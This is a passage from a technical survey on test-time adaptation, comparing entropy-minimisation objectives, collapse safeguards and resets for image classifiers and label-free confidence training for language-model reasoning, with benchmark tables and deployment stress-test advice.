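In the ZeroSiam study, Chen and colleagues argue that filtering is only a partial solution, because the images that pass can still lead the model to a constant output and a threshold that suits one type of data may not suit another. An entropy filter also weakens as the logits grow. With three classes, the threshold $0.4 \ln 3$ is 0.44. The logits (2, 1, 0) have an entropy of 0.83 and fail, but multiplying them by four reduces the entropy to 0.09, so they pass.

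The extra tests in ETA and DeYO would reject a fully collapsed model's predictions, because those predictions match the average of earlier ones and do not change when the image patches are rearranged. The model then gets no updates and stays collapsed. In the continual run on ResNet50-GN, DeYO scored 47.9% on the third corruption, 9.2% on the fourth and 0.1% on each of the last three. It averaged 13.2%, compared with 45.3% when the source weights were restored before each corruption.

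### Returning to the source weights

SAR includes a reset in case its other safeguards fail. It keeps a moving average of the entropy and restores the source weights when this average falls below a small threshold, which it treats as a sign of collapse. Niu and colleagues tested SAR on images sorted by class, adding its components one at a time.

| Version | ResNet50-GN | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|
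| Entropy only | 24.6% | 47.6% |
| With entropy filter | 31.7% | 53.1% |
| With filter and flat minima | 37.0% | 54.5% |
| With filter, flat minima and reset | 37.0% | 58.2% |

On ViT-Base, the reset's whole benefit came from snow, where accuracy rose from 19.7% to 49.1%, and frost, where it rose from 22.1% to 48.3%. The reset did not help ResNet50-GN. With every safeguard active, that network scored 22.5% on snow and 9.2% on elastic distortion, about half its unadapted accuracy on each. Either the entropy never fell far enough to trigger a reset, or the model failed again after each one.

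RDumb runs ETA and restores the source weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images, without waiting for a warning sign. Press and colleagues tested it on CCC, their 7.5-million-image benchmark. The accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 on CCC stays near 34%, 17% or 2%, depending on the difficulty level, so a fall in accuracy points to the adaptation rather than to harder images.

The table gives results for a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation. The first column of results comes from a shorter stream, in which the 15 standard corruptions follow one another. CoTTA learns from a slowly changing copy of the model and resets a random 0.1% of the weights at every step.

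| Method | 15 corruptions | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recomputed statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA did better than EATA on the shorter stream but collapsed on the two harder levels of CCC, so 750,000 images were too few to reveal the problem. EATA's weight penalty prevented the collapse on this network but not on a vision transformer, where EATA scored 38.5% on CCC-Medium, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model and 50.2% for RDumb.

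Resetting works well because ETA learns quickly. On held-out corruptions, its accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. Each reset therefore causes only a few batches of poor predictions. The interval matters little as long as it isn't too short. Accuracy in the tuning runs was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000.

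A periodic reset cannot help when a model fails within one interval. For example, Tent with ViT-Base started from fresh weights on fog and collapsed within that corruption's 782 batches. RDumb scored 8.0% with a Swin transformer on CCC-Hard, slightly below the unadapted model's 9.3%. Resets also discard useful learning when adaptation is stable. For example, Tent with ViT-Base was more accurate in the continual run than with resets.

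## Entropy and confidence objectives in language models

An image classifier makes one prediction per image, but a language model makes one for every token it generates, and each generated token becomes part of its input. At each step, the model assigns a logit to every token in its vocabulary (about 150,000 tokens in the Qwen2.5 models). The decoding software then either picks the most likely token (greedy decoding) or samples one according to the softmax probabilities.

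Output entropy can therefore fall in two ways. The model can become more certain of the next token after the same text, as a classifier can become more certain of the label for the same image. It can also write different text whose tokens are easier to predict. Most of the studies below train on unlabelled questions before deployment, so they are not strictly test-time adaptation, but they use the same objectives.

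### Scale inflation as a lower temperature

Sampling software usually has a temperature setting $T$, which divides the logits before softmax. Multiplying the logits by $s$ does the same thing:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(s z) = \mathrm{softmax}(z / T), \qquad T = 1/s$$

Suppose three possible next tokens have the logits 2, 1 and 0, and the same logits recur for ten steps.

| $s$ | Equivalent temperature | Probability of the top token | Probability of ten top tokens in a row |
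|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Greedy decoding produces the same text in every row. Sampling produces varied texts at $s = 1$ and mostly the same text at $s = 4$.

Scaling up the logits alone cannot change a classifier's accuracy, but it can change the accuracy of a language model's sampled answers. Accuracy rises on questions where the model's most likely tokens lead to the right answer and falls on the others. A fair test therefore compares the adapted model with the source model at a lower temperature, or uses greedy decoding for both.

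### What each objective rewards

Four label-free signals are common. For a sampled text $y$ with $|y|$ tokens:

- Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, summed or averaged over the text. Training lowers it.
- Log-probability, $\ln \pi(y)$, is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text it has just sampled. Its negative, averaged over many samples, estimates the entropy over whole texts.
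- Self-certainty is the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p)$ from a uniform distribution $U$ over the vocabulary to the model's next-token probabilities $p$, averaged over the text.
- Agreement is the share of sampled answers to a question that match a given answer.

Scaling up the logits improves all of them. The table uses the logits 2, 1 and 0 again and treats each token as a complete answer.

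| $s$ | Token entropy | Average log-probability | Self-certainty | Chance that two samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | −0.83 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.44 | −0.44 | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 2.92 | 0.96 |

Self-certainty has no upper limit. It also weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so lowering the logits of all the implausible tokens by 1 would raise self-certainty by almost 1 while hardly changing the text.

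A model can also lower its entropy by changing the length of its answer, without making the answer better. If an answer has 100 tokens with an entropy of 0.5 each, the sum is 50 and the average is 0.5. Cutting the answer in half reduces the sum to 25, while adding 100 tokens of perfectly predictable repetition reduces the average to 0.25.

Agreement depends only on the final answers, so it ignores the wording of the reasoning. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), a 2025 method by Zuo and colleagues, treats the majority answer among the samples as the correct label. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* minimises semantic entropy, the entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning, and reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 33.7% to 51.6% on mathematics benchmarks. A model could reach perfect agreement by answering "0" to every question, which is the counterpart of class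 collapse, but training is more likely to fail by reinforcing a common error. If a model answers "12" in 45% of samples and the correct "14" in 35%, a majority vote rewards "12".

The training method also determines which shortcut is easiest to reach. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, use token entropy both as a loss to differentiate and as a reward for reinforcement learning. The full gradient of the expected entropy has two parts:

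$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t H_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla H_t\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t H_t\Big)\nabla \ln \pi(y)\Big]$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy at step $t$. Direct minimisation follows only the left-hand term, which sharpens each next-token distribution and so allows scale inflation, as Tent does. Reinforcement learning follows only the right-hand term, which makes predictable texts more likely. With a one-token answer, $H_1$ is the same whichever token the model samples, so on average this reward neither favours any token nor enlarges the logits. The log-probability reward does differ between tokens, and its average update is a gradient-descent step on the entropy.

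### Early gains

Agarwal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 35,000 mathematics prompts and 25,000 coding prompts. They compared the label-free signals with rewards for verified answers, using GRPO or the related method RLOO. The table gives average accuracies over five mathematics and two coding benchmarks.

| Training signal | Labels | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.9% | 22.3% |
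| Correct answers, RLOO | yes | 43.9% | 27.5% |
| Correct answers, GRPO | yes | 42.1% | 25.4% |
| Token entropy, minimised directly | no | 40.2% | 22.8% |
| Token entropy as reward | no | 42.9% | 27.0% |
| Log-probability as reward | no | 41.6% | 26.4% |
| Agreement as reward | no | 40.7% | – |

The reinforcement-learning runs used early stopping on a validation set, which would hide any later decline. The gains also depended on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RLOO raised the mathematics average by about six points, while the entropy methods raised it by less than one. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this model lacks some of the reasoning behaviour that entropy minimisation would reinforce.

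*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only one prompt, a problem about wind pressure on a sail. The training minimised the average token entropy of the model's answers for ten steps, with 64 samples per step. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 29.2% to 51.1%. On four mathematics benchmarks, accuracy peaked near step 10 and then declined while the loss kept falling.

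That result depended partly on labels. Gao and colleagues chose the prompt because the model answered it correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others, which can't be determined without knowing the answer. They also report peak performance, although scores could differ by a factor of two between runs that differed only in their random seed. The same method raised Llama-3.1-8B's score only from 32.0% to 33.1%, and lowered the score of a model already trained with reinforcement learning from 49.3% to 44.5%.

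Benchmark problems in the training data could also explain why Qwen models gain so much. To rule this out, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on decontaminated data and reports that the method still improved it substantially.

### Formatting, then overconfidence

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed training for longer. The researchers ran GRPO on 7,500 mathematics problems, rewarding confidence instead of correct answers, with eight samples per problem and a small penalty for moving away from the original model. The table shows accuracy after different numbers of updates.

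| Model and reward | Test | Start | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-certainty | MATH500 | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, self-certainty | MATH500 | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, self-certainty | MATH500 | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, token entropy | MATH500 | 59.1% | 72.2% | 72.3% | 79.8% | 78.8% |
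| Qwen3-4B, token entropy | AIME2025 | 50.0% | 61.5% | 42.3% | 38.5% | 30.8% |

With the other two rewards, Qwen2.5-3B broke down within 40 updates. Its gradients became extremely large and its answers suddenly became very short.

The early gain on Qwen2.5-3B came from formatting. The grader counts an answer only if the model puts it in a box, as the prompt requires. Zhang and colleagues sorted the answers to 496 problems by correctness and format.

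| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The model solved no more problems after 20 updates than before, but almost all its right answers now counted. By 40 updates it solved fewer. Zhang and colleagues give the last total as 235, apparently because they swapped the totals for right and wrong answers in that row.

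The example answers show how greater confidence can help at first. Before training on token entropy, Qwen3-1.7B finds the right answer to a trigonometry problem but keeps proposing other ways to check it, and reaches the length limit before boxing anything. After 40 updates it finishes within the limit, but after 80 it makes an algebra error in another problem and boxes the wrong result without checking. Training also makes high-entropy words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively" rarer. For this model, their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 updates of self-certainty training.

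The two rows for Qwen3-4B fit this account. On MATH500, answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, so shorter answers helped, and accuracy rose by 20 points. On AIME2025, where the problems are harder and the limit was 20,480 tokens, accuracy first rose and then fell well below its starting point. However, the percentages suggest a test of only 26 problems, so the fall from 50.0% to 30.8% would be five problems.

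Formatting also matters in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), which found very large gains on Qwen2.5-Math models that initially scored near zero because they struggled to follow instructions. However, the paper also found gains on models that already followed instructions well.

Raising entropy, the opposite objective, can also produce an early gain. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Wang discusses an experiment in which a term that raises entropy, with no reward for correct answers, improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH500 by 27.4%. Agarwal and colleagues add that such training eventually collapses. If both raising and lowering entropy can improve performance early on, these gains are weak evidence that confidence reliably indicates correctness.

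Zhang and colleagues think a model's initial entropy determines whether it can improve. They averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then trained each mixture on self-certainty. Mixtures with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned weights started with entropies of 0.49 or more and improved clearly. A mixture with 20% started at 0.44 and improved little or not at all. But mixtures with a larger instruction-tuned share probably also make fewer formatting errors for training to correct, so the experiment doesn't isolate entropy as the cause.

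### Evidence on scale and direction

None of these experiments compares two models that differ only in whether scale inflation was blocked during training, but some of the results are still relevant to the question.

Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding for their single-answer tests, so scale alone cannot explain the early gains or the later losses in those tests. Training must have changed which token ranked highest at some decoding steps.

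Gao and colleagues measured the skewness of the logits, which is positive when a few values lie far above the rest. They pooled the logits from many answers and found higher skewness after entropy minimisation. Multiplying all the logits by the same constant leaves skewness unchanged, so uniform scaling cannot explain the increase. Skewness could have increased because the logits were scaled more at some steps than at others, or because the texts themselves changed.

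Their temperature test suggests that the gains depend partly on sampling the most likely tokens more often. The adapted models' accuracy fell steadily as the sampling temperature rose, whereas models trained with correct answers often did better at higher temperatures. If all the logits are multiplied by a constant, raising the temperature by the same factor exactly cancels the change.

Agarwal and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. Their method, EM-INF, leaves the model's weights unchanged. At each decoding step, it treats the logits as free parameters and lowers their entropy with 5 to 15 steps of gradient descent, stopping if the entropy reaches a set minimum. The most likely token keeps its rank, but the order of the others can change. Descent lowers the logit of a plausible runner-up faster than that of a token with almost no probability, so the runner-up can drop below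 the less likely token. Their baseline, adaptive temperature, only rescales the logits until the entropy is low enough. The table gives average accuracies over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Sampling at temperature 0.1 | Greedy | Adaptive temperature | EM-INF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 44.2% | 45.1% | 45.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.5% | 40.8% | 43.3% | 42.0% |
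| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.6% | 19.6% | 23.1% | 21.7% |

Pure rescaling did better than EM-INF on two of the three models. EM-INF's clearest advantage was on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, where Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 10.7% of the main problems with EM-INF and 7.6% with adaptive temperature. These percentages would fit a difference of two problems out of 65.

Lower entropy alone cannot explain why adaptive temperature beat greedy decoding, because greedy decoding is the limit of sampling as temperature approaches zero. Either some remaining randomness helped, or the differences are partly due to chance, since each method produced only one answer per question.

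### ZeroSiam on Llama-3.1-8B

Chen and colleagues tested ZeroSiam, which penalises disagreement between two outputs computed from the same features, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it answered mathematics questions. They minimised the entropy of only the first eight tokens of each answer by updating low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen weights. All the methods in the table used the same learning rate on a given benchmark, but the rate differed between benchmarks.

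| Method | Math-500 | CollegeMath | AIME24 | Minerva | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 49.20% | 25.00% | 3.33% | 20.96% | 24.62% |
| Tent | 50.00% | 24.17% | 6.67% | 20.59% | 25.36% |
| COME | 49.80% | 25.42% | 6.67% | 22.74% | 26.16% |
| ZeroSiam | 52.60% | 26.25% | 13.33% | 22.06% | 28.56% |

The average gives each benchmark equal weight, although AIME24 has 30 problems and the sample from CollegeMath has 1,200. On AIME24, ZeroSiam raised the number of problems solved from one to four. That ten-point gain accounts for 2.5 of the 3.94 points in its average gain. Over all 2,002 problems, the model solved 604 without adaptation, 598 with Tent and 642 with ZeroSiam, which is a gain of 1.9 points for ZeroSiam. Chen and colleagues don't report how much these results vary across repeated runs.

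The first eight tokens may also not be the best ones to adapt on. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* found that confidence tracked accuracy best in the last few tokens of an answer. Adapting on early tokens takes less compute, because the model doesn't have to finish its answer first, but their entropy may depend more on how an answer opens than on whether it is right.

COME's result is a limited test of a scale-blocking objective on a language model. COME solved about 20 more problems than Tent. Its stop-gradient keeps backpropagation from directly enlarging the logit norm, but COME also adds an uncertainty mass, here set to the vocabulary size, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two helped. On ImageNet-C, the stop-gradient supplied nearly all of COME's gain, but there is a reason to doubt that the same is true for the language model.

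The logit norm is a poor measure of confidence when the vocabulary is large. Suppose two plausible tokens have logits of 20 and 19, and 150,000 others are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 2. The norm is about 775, nearly all of it from tokens that the model would almost never sample. Raising the top logit from 20 to 25 lowers the entropy from about 0.6 to 0.02 and makes sampling almost deterministic, but increases the norm by only 0.02%. An objective that fixes the norm would allow nearly all of this change, and a stop-gradient on the norm would remove almost none of the gradient towards it. This reasoning follows from the formulas and still needs to be tested experimentally. Measuring scale over only the plausible tokens might work better, but the set of plausible tokens changes at every step.

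## Choosing an objective and testing whether it works

An operator who wants to adapt an image classifier in use can proceed in this order:

1. Establish what the deployment offers: gradients, source statistics, batch size, the expected mix of classes and the length of the stream.
2. Pick an objective and safeguards that work under those conditions.
3. Set the coefficients without labels from the deployment.
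4. Compare the adapted model with the unadapted one on streams designed to make adaptation fail.

### What the deployment allows

The table matches each condition to the remedies from the earlier sections.

| Condition | What fits | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| No backpropagation | Entropy rescaled to a common norm, with a separate random vector for each image | Stop-gradients, which don't change loss values |
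| Backpropagation | Stop-gradient on the logit norm, or ZeroSiam | Plain entropy |
| Source statistics | Feature alignment | – |
| No source data | Decentering or ZeroSiam, with the source weights as an anchor or for resets | Feature alignment, EATA's weight penalty |
| One image at a time | Alignment through running averages | Batch-level alignment, diversity terms that need a batch |
| One class for long periods | ZeroSiam, if gradients are available | Diversity terms, and decentering until a test has shown it to be safe |
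| A long stream | An anchor or regular resets | Any method without a limit on drift |

It helps to count the length of a stream in images. EVA-0 processes 14.08 images per second on the small edge computer used in its study. At that speed, it would finish the 750,000 images of the continual ImageNet-C protocol in less than 15 hours, so a camera that runs all week would process far more images than this protocol tests.

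If the network uses batch normalisation and the batches are large and mixed, the operator should try recomputing the normalisation statistics before choosing an objective. In the EVA-0 study, Chen and colleagues found that this alone raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.2% to 31.7%. EVA-0 reached 34.7%, so learning added only three percentage points. Networks with group or layer normalisation can't be improved by recomputing statistics in this way.

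### Accuracy and cost

Chen and colleagues measured speed and memory on the edge computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano. The accuracies are for ViT-Base on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with a reset before each corruption.

| Method | Forward passes per image | Average accuracy | Worst corruption | Images per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1 | 55.5% | 32.6% (contrast) | 28.96 | 917 MB |
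| Tent | 1, plus a backward pass | 59.6% | 2.3% (fog) | 14.03 | 3,425 MB |
| DeYO | 1 or 2, plus up to one backward pass | 65.7% | 58.4% (defocus blur) | 10.05 | 3,186 MB |
| FOA | 28 | 66.3% | 56.7% (glass blur) | 1.00 | 924 MB |
| EVA-0, entropy only | 2 | 64.6% | 54.7% (glass blur) | 14.08 | 919 MB |
| EVA-0 | 2 | 66.7% | 56.4% (glass blur) | 14.08 | 919 MB |

EVA-0's clearest advantages here are that it uses less memory than Tent and DeYO and runs faster than FOA. It is one point more accurate than DeYO, which is a small lead given how much DeYO's results vary between runs. In the CAZO study, Zhang and colleagues ran DeYO with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

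On a server, EVA-0 is about as fast as Tent. Processing 50,000 images on an A100 GPU took 241 seconds with EVA-0, 245 with Tent, 355 with DeYO and 3,597 with FOA, compared with 115 for prediction alone. EVA-0 needed 822 MB of memory and Tent 5,165 MB, but this difference matters less on a large GPU.

Extra forward passes can increase accuracy, but they take more time. CAZO scored 65.2% with four passes per image, 67.2% with eight and 69.0% with 40. On an H20 GPU, the 40-pass run took 3,127 seconds for 50,000 images, about 34 times as long as prediction alone.

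### Setting coefficients without labels

EVA-0's alignment weight $\lambda$ comes from matching the gradient sizes of its two terms. A device without backpropagation can't compute these gradients, but it can estimate their size from the slopes it measures anyway. If $g$ is the gradient of one term and $u$ a vector of independent standard normal numbers, the slope along $u$ is $g \cdot u$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g \cdot u)^2\big] = \lVert g \rVert^2$$

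The root mean square of the slopes over a few hundred images therefore estimates the typical gradient size for that term. If this estimate is 2 for the entropy and 0.004 for the alignment loss, $\lambda$ should be about 500. The operator can set $\lambda$ this way before the first update, using the same forward passes that supply the predictions.

The size of the disturbance needs less careful tuning in EVA-0 than in CAZO. For values from 0.01 to 0.1, Chen and colleagues report accuracy between 66.2% and 66.7% on ViT-Base and between 44.1% and 45.5% on ResNet50-GN. At 0.2, accuracy fell to 59.5% and 31.6%, respectively. EVA-0 predicts from the average of two disturbed outputs, so an operator can check the setting by also running a few batches through the undisturbed model. If its predicted classes often differ from EVA-0's, the disturbance is too large.

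The learning rate is harder to set, because a higher rate usually lowers the entropy faster whether or not the predictions improve. An operator with labelled source images can corrupt them and choose the rate that gives the best accuracy, as Press and colleagues did with held-out corruptions when they tuned RDumb. These corruptions should differ from those in the final test. An operator without labelled images can at least adapt the model to random noise, as in the ZeroSiam study, to see which rates change it when there is nothing to learn.

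Some settings have no rule for choosing them without labels. EVA-0 updates its output centre slowly on ViT-Base but replaces it with each batch on ResNet50-GN, and a new network could need either approach. The operator would have to try both on the simulated corruptions.

### Stress tests

A single pass over the benchmark can miss a gradual loss of accuracy. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks*, ran several methods through the 15 corruptions ten times without a reset. One was T3A, which leaves the network's weights unchanged and adjusts the classifier using class averages of test features. On an 8-bit ViT-Base, T3A scored 55.6% in the first round, above the unadapted model's 54.2%. It did not fall below the unadapted model until the seventh round, and it ended at 53.0%.

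The tests below each expose a different kind of failure.

| Test | Failure it exposes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many corruptions without a reset | Damage that builds up | DeYO on ViT-Base drops from 65.7% to 58.5%, with 18.2% on zoom blur |
| Images sorted by class | Treating a common class as a bias, or one class's statistics as a shift | FOZO on ViT-Base drops from 61.7% to 57.5% |
| One image at a time | Reliance on batch statistics | ZOA and FOZO on ResNet50-GN drop to 0.1% |
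| Random pixels | Confidence without evidence | Any lasting fall in entropy is a shortcut, since there is no class to recognise |
| A weaker model | Reliance on good initial predictions | DeYO with COME scores 0.2% on noise with ViT-Small |
| Several seeds and orders | Lucky runs | SAR on ResNet50-GN scores 35.1% in one run, but averages 37.5% over three seeds with a standard deviation of 2.2 points |
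| Clean or mildly corrupted images | Harm where the model needed no help | Tent on CIFAR-10-C loses 1.1 points under the mildest change in brightness |

The weaker-model test matters even if the operator plans to deploy a strong model. ZeroSiam (Chen et al.) notes that entropy gradients become less reliable as source accuracy falls, and a strong model can also have low accuracy in unusual conditions. After the random-pixel test, the operator should test the adapted model on labelled clean images, since a few thousand noise images may have damaged it.

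Both small and large batches need testing. FOZO scored 35.6% on ResNet50-GN with batches of eight but 25.1% with batches of 256, because all the images in a batch share one random vector and larger batches mean fewer updates.

### A quantised model on a small device

Suppose a manufacturer ships an 8-bit ViT-Base in a camera that classifies one frame at a time. The device can't run backpropagation, but the manufacturer can run 32 source images through the quantised model before shipping and store the feature statistics. The camera runs continuously, so it also needs protection against drift.

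The full EVA-0 method, which combines rescaled entropy, decentering, per-image alignment and an anchor, seems to suit these conditions. Chen and colleagues tested it with resets on quantised versions of ViT-Base.

| Method | Forward passes | 8-bit | 6-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1 | 54.1% | 47.7% |
| ZOA | 2 | 59.0% | 50.2% |
| FOA | 28 | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| EVA-0, entropy only | 2 | 64.0% | 57.9% |
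| EVA-0 | 2 | 65.6% | 59.9% |

With EVA-0, the 6-bit model is more accurate than the unadapted full-precision model, which scores 55.5%. If the manufacturer had no source images, it could leave out the alignment and lose about two points. Zhang and colleagues report higher accuracies for CAZO, 67.8% at 8 bits and 61.2% at 6 bits, but with 40 forward passes the Jetson would process less than one image per second.

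Adaptation slows the Jetson from about 29 to 14 images per second. If the camera records 20 frames per second, the device could keep up by adapting on two frames in five and only predicting on the rest, which averages about 20 frames per second. The manufacturer would have to measure this on the quantised model, because the published speeds appear to be for full precision.

Before shipping, the manufacturer should run a long stream of images from one class through the device, one at a time, because the EVA-0 study did not test decentering on such a stream. If accuracy falls, the manufacturer can hold the centre fixed or leave out decentering, and rely on alignment and the anchor, though alignment needs the same test.

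A device that repeatedly meets the same conditions, such as day, dusk and rain, might benefit from storing what it has learned. When ZOA detects a change in the images, it stores the difference between the adapted and source weights, and it later learns how to mix the stored differences. Deng and colleagues found that ZOA's accuracy in the 8-bit test rose from 59.7% in the first round to 62.8% in the tenth, while FOA with two forward passes stayed at about 58%. However, ZOA aligns the statistics of whole batches, so this camera would have to collect frames before using it.

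### A server model without source data

Suppose a company runs a downloaded classifier on a server. It can compute gradients and has large batches with images from many users. It has no source data, so it can't use feature alignment or EATA's weight penalty. It can still use resets or an anchor because it has the source weights.

The simplest choice is an existing entropy method with a stop-gradient on the logit norm. ZeroSiam is a better choice for a small or inaccurate network, where the stop-gradient has failed. The two give nearly the same accuracy on ViT-Base with shuffled images. Restoring the source weights every 1,000 steps would limit the damage from a slow collapse with either method. Separate studies support each part, so the company still has to test them together.

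The company can also keep an unadapted copy of the model and run both on a sample of the traffic. People need to label only the images on which the two models disagree, because the others can't change the difference in accuracy. Let $a$ be the number of images that only the adapted model classifies correctly, $b$ the number that only the unadapted model does, and $n$ the size of the whole sample. The estimated gain and its standard error are

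$$\frac{a-b}{n} \quad\text{and approximately}\quad \frac{\sqrt{a+b}}{n}$$

Suppose the adapted and unadapted models disagree on 200 of 1,000 images. The adapted model is right on 110 of these, the unadapted model on 60, and neither on 30. Adaptation therefore raises accuracy by 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.3 points, and measuring this takes 200 labels. Repeating the measurement every week would reveal a decline that the entropy does not show.

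### What an average hides

Tent's average accuracy of 59.6% on ViT-Base combines 2.3% on fog with an average of 63.7% on the other 14 corruptions. The model improves in most conditions but becomes useless in fog, while an operator who saw only the overall average would expect a modest gain everywhere.

Small average gains can hide less severe harm on individual corruptions. Entropy-only FOA averages 55.9% on the same network, 0.4 points above the unadapted model, but does worse on five of the 15 corruptions. On snow, accuracy falls from 62.2% to 47.8%. On the 6-bit model, ZOA gains 2.5 points on average, but its accuracy on contrast falls from 27.4% to 14.8%.

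*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* examines this problem on CIFAR-10-C. The study adapted a wide residual network that uses batch normalisation to each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, starting afresh each time, and compared three methods with the unadapted model.

| Result | Recomputed statistics | Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 12.2 points | 13.3 points | 12.3 points |
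| Gain on noise | 25.9 points | 28.0 points | 26.1 points |
| Gain on weather | 4.6 points | 5.1 points | 4.6 points |
| Combinations with lower accuracy than no adaptation | 7 of 75 | 6 of 75 | 7 of 75 |

Adaptation helped most where the model was weakest. Under impulse noise at severity 5, the hardest condition, Tent raised accuracy from 27.1% to 67.0%. Adaptation reduced accuracy under mild changes to brightness, fog, contrast and focus, where the unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate. Tent's largest loss was 1.14 points. Recomputing the statistics alone lost 0.79 points in the same condition, so most of the harm came from replacing good stored statistics rather than from minimising entropy.

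EATA's results were within 0.09 points of those from recomputed statistics on average, so its learning had almost no effect. The study attributes this to EATA's filtering of unreliable images, but the similarity threshold is a more likely cause. EATA rejects an image if its prediction has a similarity above 0.05 to the average prediction. This threshold suits 1,000 classes, where a confident prediction has a similarity of 0.03 to an evenly spread average. With ten classes, the similarity to such an average is always at least 0.32, so on CIFAR-10-C the filter would reject every image once the average had evened out. An operator can catch this by recording the share of images that pass the filter and how far the weights have moved.

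The study also found no collapse over 256 batches without a reset. With Tent, accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when the noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions. This is weak evidence about larger problems, because Press and colleagues found that Tent's long-run collapse appears on ImageNet-scale data but not on CIFAR-10-C.

### Why results from different papers do not pool

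The next table shows average accuracies that four studies report for ViT-Base on ImageNet-C at severity 5 with resets. The studies are FOA (Niu et al.), EVA-0 (Chen et al.), CAZO (Zhang et al.) and ZOTTA (a different Zhang et al.). The unadapted model scores 55.5% in all four.

| Method | FOA study | EVA-0 study | CAZO study | ZOTTA study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.8% | 59.6% |
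| SAR | 62.7% | 62.7% | 62.7% | 62.7% |
| FOA | 66.3% | 66.3% | 65.8% | 62.4% |
| DeYO | – | 65.7% | 64.7% | 68.2% |
| ZOA | – | 61.3% | 67.5% | – |

DeYO scores below EVA-0's 66.7% in the EVA-0 study, but its score in the ZOTTA study is higher than 66.7%. The gap between the two studies' results for the same method can be larger on other networks. On ResNet50-GN, SAR scores 35.1% in the EVA-0 study and 46.8% in the ZOTTA study.

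The results for Tent and SAR in the FOA, EVA-0 and ZOTTA studies match to one decimal place on every corruption. The studies share an author, and the later ones probably reused earlier results, so the matching columns are unlikely to be three independent replications.

FOA scored lower in the ZOTTA study because Zhang and colleagues limited it to the same number of forward passes as their own method, well below its usual 28.

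Stream length explains another difference. In the FOZO study, Wang and Wang used 5,000 images per corruption, a tenth of the usual number, and did not reset the model. FOA with 28 passes scored 61.3% there, compared with 66.6% in the EVA-0 study's continual run, which used 50,000. DeYO beats Tent by 60.8% to 58.3% with 5,000 images per corruption but loses by 58.5% to 63.1% with 50,000, because the longer stream gives it time to fail.

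The gap for ZOA, 67.5% against 61.3%, is harder to explain. According to the CAZO study, all zeroth-order methods used 20 perturbations, but one of its tables lists two forward passes for ZOA and a running time of 398 seconds. Prediction alone took 93 seconds, so 20 perturbations would have taken far longer than 398. CAZO took 417 seconds for four passes, which suggests that ZOA may also have used about four. More passes could explain only part of the gap, because going from two passes to 28 raised ZOA's accuracy by 3.2 points, about half the difference, in Wang and Wang's tests.

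The learning rate could account for the rest. The CAZO study reports using 0.01 for all algorithms, while the EVA-0 study used 0.0005 for ZOA's normalisation parameters. But SAR has the same accuracy on every corruption in both studies, and the EVA-0 study ran it at 0.001, so the CAZO study may not have used 0.01 for every method. Only rerunning ZOA with both sets of settings would identify the cause.

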